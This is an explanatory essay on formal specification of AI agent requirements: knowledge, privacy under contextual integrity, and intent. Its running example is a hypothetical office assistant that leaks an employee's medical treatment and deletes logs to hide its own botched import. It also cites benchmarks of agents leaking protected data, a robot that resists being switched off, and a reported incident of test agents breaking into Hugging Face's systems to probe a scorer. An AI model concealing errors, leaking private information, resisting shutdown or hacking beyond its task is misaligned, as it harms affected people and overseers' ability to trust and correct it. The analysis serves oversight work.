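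This leniency matters more for the asking rule. Suppose the manager writes "delete the file I sent Priya the day after Omar moved the review". The assistant has read the mailbox and the calendar, which together identify one file, so *which* is true and the rule doesn't require a question. But a model that has failed to combine the two should still ask. Moses therefore distinguishes two tasks for developers: getting the necessary information to the agent, and making sure the agent detects that it has this information. K covers only the first. For the second, a developer can require the agent to name the steps its claim relies on, which brings back the grounding requirement and its semantic propositions.

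### The local state of a language model

To apply K to a language model, one has to define the model's local state. Moses's rule of thumb is to include the information the agent may use when deciding what to do. The obvious candidate is the *context window*, the text the model receives as input at each step. One might add its *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while processing text.

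If every run uses the same model, adding the model's weights and activations makes no difference. The weights are the same at every point, so they cannot distinguish one point from another. The activations follow from the weights and the context, apart from rounding differences.

This has an odd result for what the model learned in training. If a certain function is in the same file in every run, the agent knows the function's location by definition, even if the training data never mentioned it. If the location varies between runs but the weights do not, the agent never knows the location without looking. The runs can represent a memory from training only if they begin before training, so that a different repository could lead to different weights. Elkoussy and Perez classified many correct answers as ungrounded, and whether those answers were knowledge depends on when the runs begin.

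The context window also differs from the log, because software often shortens a long context by replacing early steps with a summary. Suppose the assistant reads at step 3 that `project_archive` has a backup, a summary at step 200 omits this, and the assistant deletes the archive at step 201. The log satisfies "check for a backup before deleting", but the assistant no longer knows that there is a backup if the summary would have read the same after a check that found none. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi observe that an agent generally needs unlimited memory to never forget, and that a finite-state machine is therefore the typical example of an agent that forgets. Bozzelli and colleagues use a definition that compares everything the agent has ever observed, so it would count this assistant as knowing about the backup. Moses's definition is better for an agent with a limited context, because it uses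 only the current local state.

A model may also ignore part of its context. Suppose it reports "Files deleted" whether or not the listing still shows the folder. When the deletion succeeds, the listing supports the report, but the report does not depend on the listing. A tester can detect this by changing the listing and running the model again. Like the tests for information leaks, this takes at least two runs.

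#### Does it have beliefs at all?

Because K is external, the three rules apply to a language model even if talk of its beliefs is only a figure of speech. Moses considers the objection that a ten-line program has no soul, and answers that designers can still ascribe knowledge to it. Honesty, however, depends on whether the model has beliefs, because it compares what the model asserts with what it believes.

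*No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) treats the absence of explicit beliefs as the central problem. Earlier software agents often stored their beliefs, desires and intentions in data structures that a verifier could inspect. According to the paper, language models have no explicit representation of beliefs or commitments that a verifier could depend on. This is a serious difficulty for the classical approach of reading knowledge from data structures, but much less of one for K, which needs only a local state and a set of runs.

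Nieves and colleagues propose verifying what the model says instead. A verifying program questions the agent on a topic, or observes its conversation with a person, and translates each assertion into a logical rule of the form "this conclusion follows from these premises". It then checks whether these rules contradict one another, the rules of the dialogue or a list of required properties. For example, an agent that asserts that q follows from p and r follows from q violates a requirement that r not follow from p. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they describe translating real conversations into logic as an open problem.

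Even with a perfect translation, the method would test whether an agent's assertions are consistent with one another and with the stated requirements, not whether the agent knows what it asserts. An assistant that always took "accepted" to mean "deleted" would pass unless the requirements ruled out that inference.

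## Appropriateness of what the agent discloses

The manager's second complaint was that the assistant told a whole team about Priya's chemotherapy. Priya was starting treatment and had told her manager so, but the assistant was wrong to pass this on to people she had not told. A rule that kept medical facts from everyone would have forbidden Priya's own message as well as the assistant's email, so a useful rule has to allow the first flow of information and forbid the second, even though both carry the same fact.

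### The five parameters of a flow

*Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, draws this distinction. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social context, such as health care, education, friendship or employment. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues write that these norms depend on the roles of the sender, the recipient and the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or notice.

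| Parameter | Priya's message | The assistant's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An employee | The assistant, acting for the manager |
| Recipient | Her manager | Her colleagues |
| Subject | Priya | Priya |
| Type of information | Medical treatment | Medical treatment |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Without her consent |

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that changing any one of the five can change what people expect. The same email would have been acceptable if Priya had agreed to it, or if it had gone only to a personnel officer arranging her sick leave.

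### Norms as formulas over traces

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum et al., 2006) formalizes part of the theory in temporal logic. A trace in the model alternates between states and actions. Each state records people's roles and what each person knows, and receiving a message adds its contents to the recipient's knowledge.

Three predicates do most of the work. The predicate send(p₁, p₂, m) means that p₁ sends message m to p₂, contains(m, q, t) means that m contains information of type t about q, and inrole(p, r) means that p has role r. A *positive norm* says that a transmission may occur if a condition holds. A *negative norm* says that it may occur only if a condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, take over this structure. Without their additions, the general formula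 is

G ∀p₁, p₂, m, q, t: (send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)) → ((φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₖ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₙ⁻)),

where φ₁⁺ to φₖ⁺ are the positive norms and φ₁⁻ to φₙ⁻ the negative ones. In words, whenever anyone sends anyone a message that contains information about somebody, at least one positive norm must permit it and every negative norm must be satisfied. One failed negative norm therefore outweighs any number of permissions.

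The formula is first-order because it quantifies over people, messages and types of information. In a small office, a developer can avoid the quantifiers by writing out every case. With 12 employees and five types of information, there are 12 × 12 × 5 = 720 propositions of the form "the assistant tells p something of type t about q", and LTLf can handle the rest of the formula. Enforcement in the 2006 work was likewise limited to propositional temporal logic, according to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), although later monitors cover parts of first-order logic.

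### A HIPAA norm worked through

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs health information in the United States. One of its clauses, §164.506(c)(2), lets a "covered entity", such as a hospital, disclose protected health information for treatment by a health care provider. DeYoung and colleagues write it as a positive norm:

activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈ phi) ∧ (u ∈ treatment(p₂)).

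The sender is acting as a covered entity, the recipient is acting as a health care provider for the subject q, the information is a kind of protected health information (phi), and the purpose u of the message is treatment by that recipient.

Suppose a hospital sends Priya's blood results to her oncologist so the oncologist can plan her treatment. All four conditions hold, so the norm permits the message. If the hospital sends the same results to her employer, the second condition fails, and the message is unlawful unless another positive norm permits it.

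Suppose the hospital also sends notes from Priya's psychotherapy to the oncologist, again for treatment. These notes are also protected health information, so the positive norm still holds. But §164.508(a)(2) is a negative norm that allows disclosure of psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorization, apart from a few exceptions. If Priya has not authorized the disclosure and no exception applies, the general formula is false.

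### The email about Priya

HIPAA doesn't apply to the assistant's case, because an office manager is not a covered entity. The office needs its own norm, for example that nobody acting for the manager may tell colleagues about an employee's health unless the employee has agreed. Let *tell* be true at a step where the assistant emails Priya's colleagues something about her health, and *agree* at a step where she consents to this. The norm is then "agree before tell", which has the same form as "approve before refund". The assistant's trace violates it permanently at step 3, so a program between the model and its tools could have blocked the email, while allowing one that said only "Friday's review has moved to Tuesday at 10:00".

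Of the manager's four complaints, this is the one that best supports reducing requirements to ordinary temporal rules. Once every predicate has a value at every step, the general formula divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so appropriateness in the sense of Barth and colleagues is a trace property. It needs no new operator and no comparison between runs. What it needs is somebody to supply the values:

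| What the rule needs | At step 3 | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the email to the team | True | The log |
| The recipients are Priya's colleagues | True | The staff directory |
| The email says that Priya is starting chemotherapy | True | A person or a judge model |
| Chemotherapy counts as health information | True | Whoever writes the policy |
| Priya has agreed | False | The log, if she agrees in writing |

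The last row can fail the indistinguishability test. If Priya had told her manager in the corridor that the team could know, this norm would have permitted the email, but the assistant would have left the same seven-step trace. The remedy is to record the missing fact, as with Omar's reason for moving the review.

### Judgements inside the predicates

#### What a message contains

DeYoung and colleagues do not define "contains", because classifying free text was too complex, and leave people to decide whether a message contains a given kind of information. All but one of the clauses they formalised depend on this predicate. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, use a second predicate, "tagged", for the labels a sender attaches to a message. A program can check a label, but the label may be wrong. If the assistant had tagged its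 email "scheduling", a rule about tags would have allowed the email.

A message can also reveal something it does not state. The 2006 model has rules for deriving one type of information from another, so a policy could include the rule that a weekly appointment at an oncology clinic reveals a cancer diagnosis. Readers may infer more by combining a message with what they already know, which the log may not contain.

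No such rule covers a colleague who infers something from what is left unsaid, as in the example of Priya's wedding. Unlike "no email discloses an illness", the requirement that nobody can infer an illness from the emails is not a trace property.

#### Which context applies

People have several roles at once. Suppose one of Priya's colleagues is also the friend who drives her to the clinic. The manager could properly discuss the treatment with him as her friend, but not as a member of the team. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish between holding a role, which begins and ends with recorded actions, and being active in it, which can change at any moment. Whether someone is active in a role is much harder to log. How contexts arise is also unsettled. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), a progress note on a mathematical model of the theory, reports progress on enforcing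 norms but says that more work is needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

#### Purposes and beliefs

The treatment norm depends on why the hospital sends the results. Another HIPAA clause lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, and its formula contains the predicate "believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime". A person has to decide whether such predicates are true. For purposes, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes checking whether an agent planning for the stated purpose could have taken the same actions. Two hospitals can send identical messages with different purposes or suspicions, so these conditions fail the indistinguishability test unless the log records the purpose or suspicion.

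### Two whole statutes

DeYoung and colleagues wrote formulas for every transmission-related requirement in HIPAA and in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which governs financial institutions. Earlier formalisations had covered only a few clauses of each law. The formulas, together with the legal text and explanations, run to about 120 pages.

The two laws have opposite defaults. HIPAA has 58 positive norms, seven negative norms and 19 exceptions, and it forbids any disclosure that its clauses don't permit. GLBA has no explicit positive norms, only five negative norms and ten exceptions, and it allows a disclosure unless a clause forbids it. An office has to choose one of these defaults for its assistant. Under the first, the assistant could not write "Omar is on holiday" until somebody had added a norm for it. Under the second, it could disclose anything that nobody had thought to forbid,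 as happened when the team learned about Priya.

One GLBA clause lets a company that receives customer data from a bank pass it to a third company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The formula applies the same norms to an imagined message from the bank to the third company, using the roles and history in the actual trace. It doesn't depend on what the bank would have done, so the clause defines a trace property even though it appears to go beyond single runs.

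Formalising this clause also exposed a loophole. The clause binds only companies that received the data directly from the bank, so the third company can pass the data on to anyone. DeYoung and colleagues propose a corrected formula that traces the data back to its source. A developer whose agent delegates to subagents would need a similar rule, or a subagent that got Priya's message second-hand could forward it.

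They also estimated how much human work each clause would take to enforce:

| Audit effort per disclosure | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| More, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

The first row relies on preparation. A bank's lawyers can approve one standard privacy notice, so no one has to read each copy. A hospital can give its information desk access only to directory information, so the desk cannot disclose anything else. The office could do the same by replacing free-text emails about absences with a tool that takes only a name and a date. A program could then determine what every such message contains, but the assistant would be less flexible.

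### Audits over incomplete logs

For the remaining clauses, Garg and colleagues divide predicates into *objective* ones, which a program can decide from the log or by calculation, and *subjective* ones, which a person must decide. They treat the log as incomplete, so each statement about it is true, false or unknown. Their algorithm takes a log and a policy, checks as much of the policy as it can from the log, and returns a *residual policy* containing the conditions that are still undecided. When someone adds information to the log, the algorithm runs again on the residual policy.

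Suppose the policy says that any email to a colleague must either contain nothing about Priya's health or come after her consent, and that the log covers emails but not conversations. The audit of the assistant's morning would go like this:

1. The log shows the email at step 3 but settles neither condition. The algorithm returns "the email contains nothing about Priya's health, or Priya had agreed".
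2. A reviewer reads the email and records that it mentions chemotherapy. The algorithm returns "Priya had agreed".
3. The manager asks Priya, who says she had not. The algorithm returns "false", which means that the email violated the policy.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops. They also prove that any later version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one, so the reviewer can concentrate on the open conditions without missing a violation. They estimate that a program could settle every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

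Such an audit finds a violation only after the team has read the email. Hospitals have a good reason to accept this, because making a doctor wait for permission to open a record could delay care. An email about a rescheduled meeting can wait a minute, so an office should evaluate the subjective predicates before the assistant sends anything. Few managers want to approve every email, so a language model will probably do the evaluation.

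### How often current assistants over-disclose

Language models on their own do not reliably judge what is appropriate to disclose. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework (the software that runs the model and its tools) on 936 office tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and chat. In one example, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive record from the candidate's background check.

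For each task, the researchers drew up a contract that lists the protected facts, whom each is about, and who must not receive it. The agent never sees the contract. Afterwards, GPT-5.4 reads the contract and the trace and reports any protected fact that reached a prohibited person. The contract fixes the norm in advance and the judge model supplies only the semantic propositions, so the requirement is an ordinary "never" rule.

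| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
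| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These percentages overstate leakage in ordinary use. The researchers worded the tasks to encourage over-sharing, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing, although they never asked for protected facts outright. They also kept only tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The differences between agents are more informative. The share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher under OpenClaw than under Claude Code, so a developer cannot judge an assistant by its model alone. The last column also matters, because a system satisfies a trace property only if all its runs do, and a single clean run is weak evidence of that.

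The agents leaked conventionally sensitive facts less often. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They also broke rules on health data less often than broad rules on personal data. A simple pattern filter can find a card number, but it would be less useful for the booking details and preferences that the agents leaked most often.

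*Capable but Careless* (2026) also found that task completion is a poor indicator of discretion. Among 15 agents that operate a computer through its screen, leakage differed by more than 80 percentage points between agents that were about equally useful.

According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), Lan and colleagues substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure, without loss of task performance, by using reinforcement learning on a small synthetic dataset to teach models the norms of contextual integrity. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) objects that the model still decides who ought to receive a document, so these decisions vary as much as the model does. This is a reason to give a judge model narrow questions. "Does this email mention Priya's health?" keeps the norm in the formula, where the office can read and change it, whereas "Is this email appropriate?" requires the model to decide the norm as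 well.

Earlier tests were simpler. In ConfAIde, a benchmark of written scenarios, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) expanded privacy norms into short stories and then into synthetic records of agent sessions. It tested both a model's answers about each case and its next action. Models leaked substantially even when instructed to protect privacy.

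### Is this still contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* that most such work misapplies the theory. They checked nine studies, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, against four tenets: privacy is appropriate flow, appropriate flows conform to privacy norms, all five parameters are needed to describe a flow, and the norms must be ethically legitimate. Seven of the nine used all five parameters, but only one adopted the theory's definition of privacy, and none met either tenet about norms.

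The studies do not meet the second tenet because they used laws or survey answers in place of norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Patients may dislike doctors' duty to report certain diseases, but the duty serves public health, which is one of the purposes of medicine. Under the theory, judging whether a norm is legitimate requires examining who gains and who loses from a new flow, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of its context. None of the nine studies did this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that models' verdicts change when a question is reworded or its answer options are reordered, and that none of the studies controlled for this.

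The criticism also applies to the newer benchmark. Guo, Chen and colleagues keep a protected fact only if it meets two conditions. A model playing three characters, from privacy-minded to unconcerned, must agree each time that disclosing the fact would be inappropriate, and a further check must find that a policy or law prohibits the disclosure. That is stricter than a single survey, but it still combines simulated preferences with legal texts. The contracts also leave out the transmission principle, so a fact that Priya had agreed to share with one colleague would need a new contract.

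The logicians had claimed less. Barth and colleagues say that they formalise "some aspects" of the theory, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that calling a formula a norm does not imply that it captures an appropriate social norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework are useful for checking legal compliance or preferences, as long as researchers describe the result as such a check. Their criticism therefore does not rule out this limited use of the temporal formula. The formula can show that the assistant's email broke the office's norm, but not that the norm is right, which depends on the office and its employees rather than on any trace.

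Some critics reject the theory as a legal standard. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that courts applying it would systematically favour companies that want more data, to the detriment of individual privacy.

### Tone and other kinds of appropriateness

A message can be inappropriate without disclosing anything, like a joke in a letter of condolence or a curt "Noted." in reply to Priya's news. Rules against these messages, such as G(send → ¬flippant), have the same structure as the disclosure rule, with the sender's and recipient's roles as further conditions. "Flippant" is a semantic proposition, and somebody has to set the standard for it, since few offices have written norms on tone.

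Whether a message is appropriate can also depend on facts outside the log. For example, a cheerful reminder would be inappropriate if the recipient's father had died that morning. If the manager wants the assistant to be equally polite to everyone, a tester has to compare messages. A brusque email to a junior employee may meet the office's standard but still be unfair if the assistant writes more warmly to a senior employee in the same situation. If the two emails belong to different sessions, the tester would have to compare runs by changing the recipient's rank and running the assistant again.

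## Intent behind a sequence of actions

The manager's third complaint was that the assistant deleted `import_logs` to hide a data import it had botched. An assistant that only wanted to free space could have left the same trace, so a rule that distinguishes the two needs information that is not in the trace. Which information it needs depends on how intent is defined, and logicians and computer scientists have proposed definitions that sometimes give different results for the same deletion.

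### Ends, means, side effects and motives

If the assistant deletes the logs so that nobody learns of the botched import, its *intended outcome* is that the mistake stays hidden, and the disappearance of the logs is its *means*. If the logs also held timings that Omar uses to plan imports, and the assistant knew this but did not care, the loss of the timings is a *foreseen side effect*. A *motive* is the agent's reason for wanting the outcome. One assistant may want the manager to keep using it, and another may want to spare the manager the worry, but both intend to hide the mistake.

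*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) studies the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning its reasons for choosing one action over another. It separates *direct intent*, which covers only outcomes the agent wants, from *indirect intent*, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He directly intends the payout but not the loss of the car. Indirect intent is useful because without it, somebody who bombs a plane for the insurance would not intend the deaths. A rule against deleting records "in order to hide a mistake" covers only direct intent, so it does not protect Omar's timings.

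### A goal the agent does not drop

The classic logical account dates from 1990, when Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built intention from beliefs and goals. Let B p again mean that the agent believes p, and let goal(p) mean that it wants p to become true at some point. An agent has a *persistent goal* p when

goal(p) ∧ B ¬p ∧ [(B p ∨ B G ¬p) before ¬goal(p)].

An agent may be committed to a goal p in the sense that it wants p, believes that p is not yet true, and keeps wanting p until it believes that p has come true or never will. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* calls such an agent fanatically committed, in contrast to one whose commitment is relative to some further condition. An office assistant should have the relative kind of commitment. If it frees space because the manager asked, it should stop when the manager withdraws the request.

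A single run can contain evidence that a goal is persistent. Let p be "no record of the botched import exists", and suppose a copy of the logs turns up on a backup after step 6. An assistant with the persistent goal p will try to delete that copy too, while an assistant that wanted to free space on the shared drive has no reason to.

The last part of the formula has the same form as "approve before refund". If the trace recorded the agent's beliefs and goals at every step, having a persistent goal would be an ordinary trace property. But nothing in a language model's log corresponds to goal(p). Ward and colleagues also point out that these logics usually take intention as given and are hard to combine with statistical learning.

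An agent can also have a goal but take an action that serves it for some other reason. An assistant may have wanted the record gone all week and still delete the logs today only because the disk is full. To exclude this case, a definition of intent has to require that the agent chose the action because of the goal.

### The log deletion in numbers

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a counterfactual to connect an agent's actions to its intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen a different action had the one it took made no difference to that outcome.

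In a simplified example, the assistant can free the space it needs by deleting the logs or by clearing a cache. It assigns a value of 10 to freeing the space and 5 to hiding the mistake. Deleting the logs carries a penalty of 2, and clearing the cache carries a penalty of 1.

- Deleting the logs is worth 10 + 5 − 2 = 13.
- Clearing the cache is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The assistant deletes the logs because it values that action at 10 and clearing the cache at 9. Hiding the mistake accounts for 2 of the 10. If the deletion no longer hid the mistake, it would be worth only 8, and the assistant would clear the cache instead. The assistant therefore intended the concealment.

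The formal definition gives the same result. It leaves the chosen action unchanged and guarantees the outcome under the alternative as well. If the mistake were sure to stay hidden anyway, clearing the cache would be worth 10 + 5 − 1 = 14, which is more than 13. Both calculations shift the comparison by 5 because the values here are additive.

The loss of Omar's timings counts as a side effect. Clearing the cache would still have a value of 9 if that loss were guaranteed, so losing the timings gave the assistant no reason to delete the logs.

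#### What the agent could have done instead

The full definition has two more parts. It compares the action a with a *reference set* of alternatives, REF(a), and it allows for several reasons at once. An agent intends to affect the outcomes O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

1. With the outcomes in O′ fixed as a would leave them, at least one action in REF(a) has an expected value at least as high as that of a.
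2. No smaller part of O′ is enough to achieve this.

The choice of reference set matters. The table gives the value of each alternative when certain outcomes are guaranteed, for comparison with the value of deleting the logs, which is 13.

| Guaranteed outcomes | Clearing the cache | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Space freed | 9 | 10 |
| Mistake hidden | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 14 | 15 |

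If the reference set contains only clearing the cache, the assistant intended to hide the mistake but not to free space, since it would have freed the space either way. If the set contains only doing nothing, the assistant intended both, because neither guarantee alone brings the value up to 13. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of somebody choosing between two jobs with the same pay. Money is one of her reasons for taking the job over unemployment, but not for taking it over the other job.

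Under both reference sets, the assistant was trying to conceal something. Whether it was also trying to do what the manager asked depends on which set is used. No further fact about the run settles that, so the manager has to specify which alternatives count.

Definitions also differ on which outcome the agent intended. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death that follows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition handles this by treating the best outcome the agent thought possible as the intended one. Ward and colleagues object that this fails for an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The best possible outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, so the 2018 definition says the algorithm intends this, even though it cannot influence it. Their own definition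 considers outcomes only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes a difference, so the algorithm intends the viewing that its addictive videos cause but not the viewing time from users who are asleep.

Their version also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives, because it could skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. This is useful for rules that forbid certain aims, since those rules should still apply when the agent adopts a forbidden aim as a means to a harmless goal.

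### Intent as a pattern of behaviour

Nobody can read utilities off a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intent that doesn't need them. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone else guarantees that outcome. As in the utility-based definition, the guarantee must include nothing superfluous.

The table compares two assistants. Assistant A has the values above. Assistant B does not care about hiding mistakes, but it takes a penalty of 3 for clearing the cache because it finds the cache tool awkward to use. Each cell gives the value of deleting the logs, followed by the value of clearing the cache.

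| Circumstances | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| As they were | 13, 9 | 8, 7 |
| The record of the import is already gone | 13, 14 | 8, 7 |
| The manager already knows about the import | 8, 9 | 8, 7 |

In the original case, assistants A and B both delete the logs and leave the same trace. In the other two cases, deleting the logs can no longer affect whether the mistake stays hidden, so A clears the cache instead, while B still deletes the logs.

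The behavioural definition fails the system-dependence test. If A went on deleting the logs even when the manager already knew, and even when the record had already gone, the verdict on its original run would change even though the run itself had not. The subjective definition uses only what the agent believed and valued at the time, together with a fixed reference set, so a trace that recorded these would be enough to decide what the agent intended. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that maximises its expected utility under any change to its environment and departs from an alternative only for a strict gain. For such an agent, a developer could use enough reruns in place of the missing record of its values. How close language models come to this ideal is an open question.

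#### Purpose as planning

In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing use a modified Markov decision process to check whether planning for a stated purpose could have led to an agent's actions. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities and earns a reward. Their version excludes redundant actions, which contribute nothing to the purpose.

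This works surprisingly well on the manager's morning. The request was to free 10 GB, and the folders held 12, 185 and 3 GB. Either of the two larger folders is enough alone, but the 3 GB in `import_logs` are not, so deleting `import_logs` is always redundant. An auditor who treats each folder as a separate deletion would flag it from the trace. The auditor could not tell why the folder was deleted, because an assistant that carelessly deletes everything it finds fails in the same way as one with something to hide.

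If the logs had taken up 12 GB, deleting them would have fitted the purpose perfectly, whatever the assistant's actual aim. Once the model of the office is fixed, whether the actions could have served this purpose is a trace property, but whether the assistant took them for that purpose is not.

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticises the usual practice of treating purposes as mere identifiers. A delete tool that required a purpose as an argument would receive "free space" in both runs.

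#### How hard the agent pushed

Another approach measures how far an agent went towards an outcome. Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use an *intention quotient*, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines as

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

P_agent is the probability of the outcome given how the agent behaves, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any available behaviour could have produced. Suppose a nightly clean-up job has a 10% chance of deleting the logs whatever the assistant does. The assistant can then set the probability of deletion anywhere from 0.1 to 1. If its behaviour makes that probability 0.82, the quotient (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8.

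The method also considers how much the agent could affect the outcome. If the clean-up job were 98% certain to delete the logs, even a quotient of 1 would be weak evidence, because the assistant could have changed the probability by at most 0.02. When the agent has enough influence, a quotient above an upper threshold counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one below a lower threshold counts as evidence against it. In other cases, the method generates variations on the situation and averages over them.

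The quotient needs no utilities, but it can't distinguish aims from side effects. Assistant B always deletes the logs, so its quotient for "the record disappears" is 1, even though B is indifferent to the record. A high quotient shows only that the agent behaved as an agent with that aim would.

### Hard cases

#### More than one sufficient reason

If the example had no cache, the assistant could only delete the logs or do nothing. Deleting them would still be worth 8 without the concealment and 5 − 2 = 3 without the freed space. Either reason alone is enough for the assistant to delete the logs, so by the simple test it intended neither outcome. Applying the test to sets of outcomes solves this problem. If both outcomes were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 15, so the assistant intended both.

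Whether the assistant intended to hide its mistake depends on which outcomes the model counts. Suppose the cache is available again and clearing it loses 4 points for effort, so that deleting the logs wins by 13 to 6. If clearing the cache is the only alternative in the reference set, guaranteeing the concealment raises its score only to 11, and guaranteeing the space as well adds nothing. Under the definition, the assistant therefore had no intention. But if effort also counts as an outcome, giving the alternative the same concealment and effort as deletion raises its score to 10 + 5 − 2 = 13. The assistant then intended both to hide the mistake and to save itself trouble. Anyone writing a rule against acting for a forbidden aim has to decide whether it covers an aim that was one reason among several, or only an aim that changed the choice.

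#### No stable preferences

In the original example, the assistant deletes the logs only if hiding the mistake is worth more than 1 to it. A language model may behave as if hiding the mistake were worth 5 under one wording of the prompt and nothing under another, and it may act differently on two runs of the same prompt. There is then no single choice to compare with a counterfactual one, but we can compare how often the model deletes the logs in each case.

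Suppose a tester finds that the model deletes the logs in 80 of 100 reruns, but in only 30 of 100 when the manager already knows about the import. If telling the manager never makes a deletion more likely, the chance to hide the mistake accounts for 50 of the 80 deletions. This is good evidence about the model, but it gives only a probability of about 63% that the chance to hide the mistake led to the deletion in the run the manager is complaining about.

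A commenter on the post *Why Did My Model Do That?* suggests that what a model "wants" may be underdetermined, and that investigators should ask which pattern of reasoning a situation activated and how robust that pattern is. The answers may be enough for a developer who wants to prevent the assistant from deleting logs again, but they don't tell a manager why it deleted them on this occasion.

#### Harm by mistake

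Suppose the assistant deleted `import_logs` because it thought the folder was a duplicate. The deletion hid the botched import, but the assistant did not intend to hide it. This would be true even if the assistant had wanted the record gone but did not know that this folder contained the record. The philosophical literature has an equivalent case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nerves, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by that accident.

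An agent can deserve blame for harm it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intent and allow it to depend on what the agent should have believed, as with a doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug. A rule that only forbids bad aims would excuse a careless assistant. It would also prohibit failed attempts, since an assistant that deletes the logs to hide its mistake has the same intent even if a forgotten backup preserves them.

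### What counts as evidence in a language model

#### Recorded reasoning

Before acting, current models reason in a text called a *chain of thought*, which developers can log. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The early explanation was that they wanted the answer key. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automated scorer worked. The newsletter Platformer then corrected its account of the motive, although the agents' actions were the same under both explanations.

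The agents' behavior also supports the new explanation. Before the break-in, they had already worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They carried on anyway, so by the counterfactual definition they were not after the answers. They continued because they believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained an answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Because the agents' aim depended on a false belief, it would have been hard to guess from the real test set-up alone, but it appeared in their recorded reasoning.

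This evidence is limited because the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it under changed circumstances. The investigation did not cover whether the agents they studied would have done worse things in other situations, or how training had produced the behaviour.

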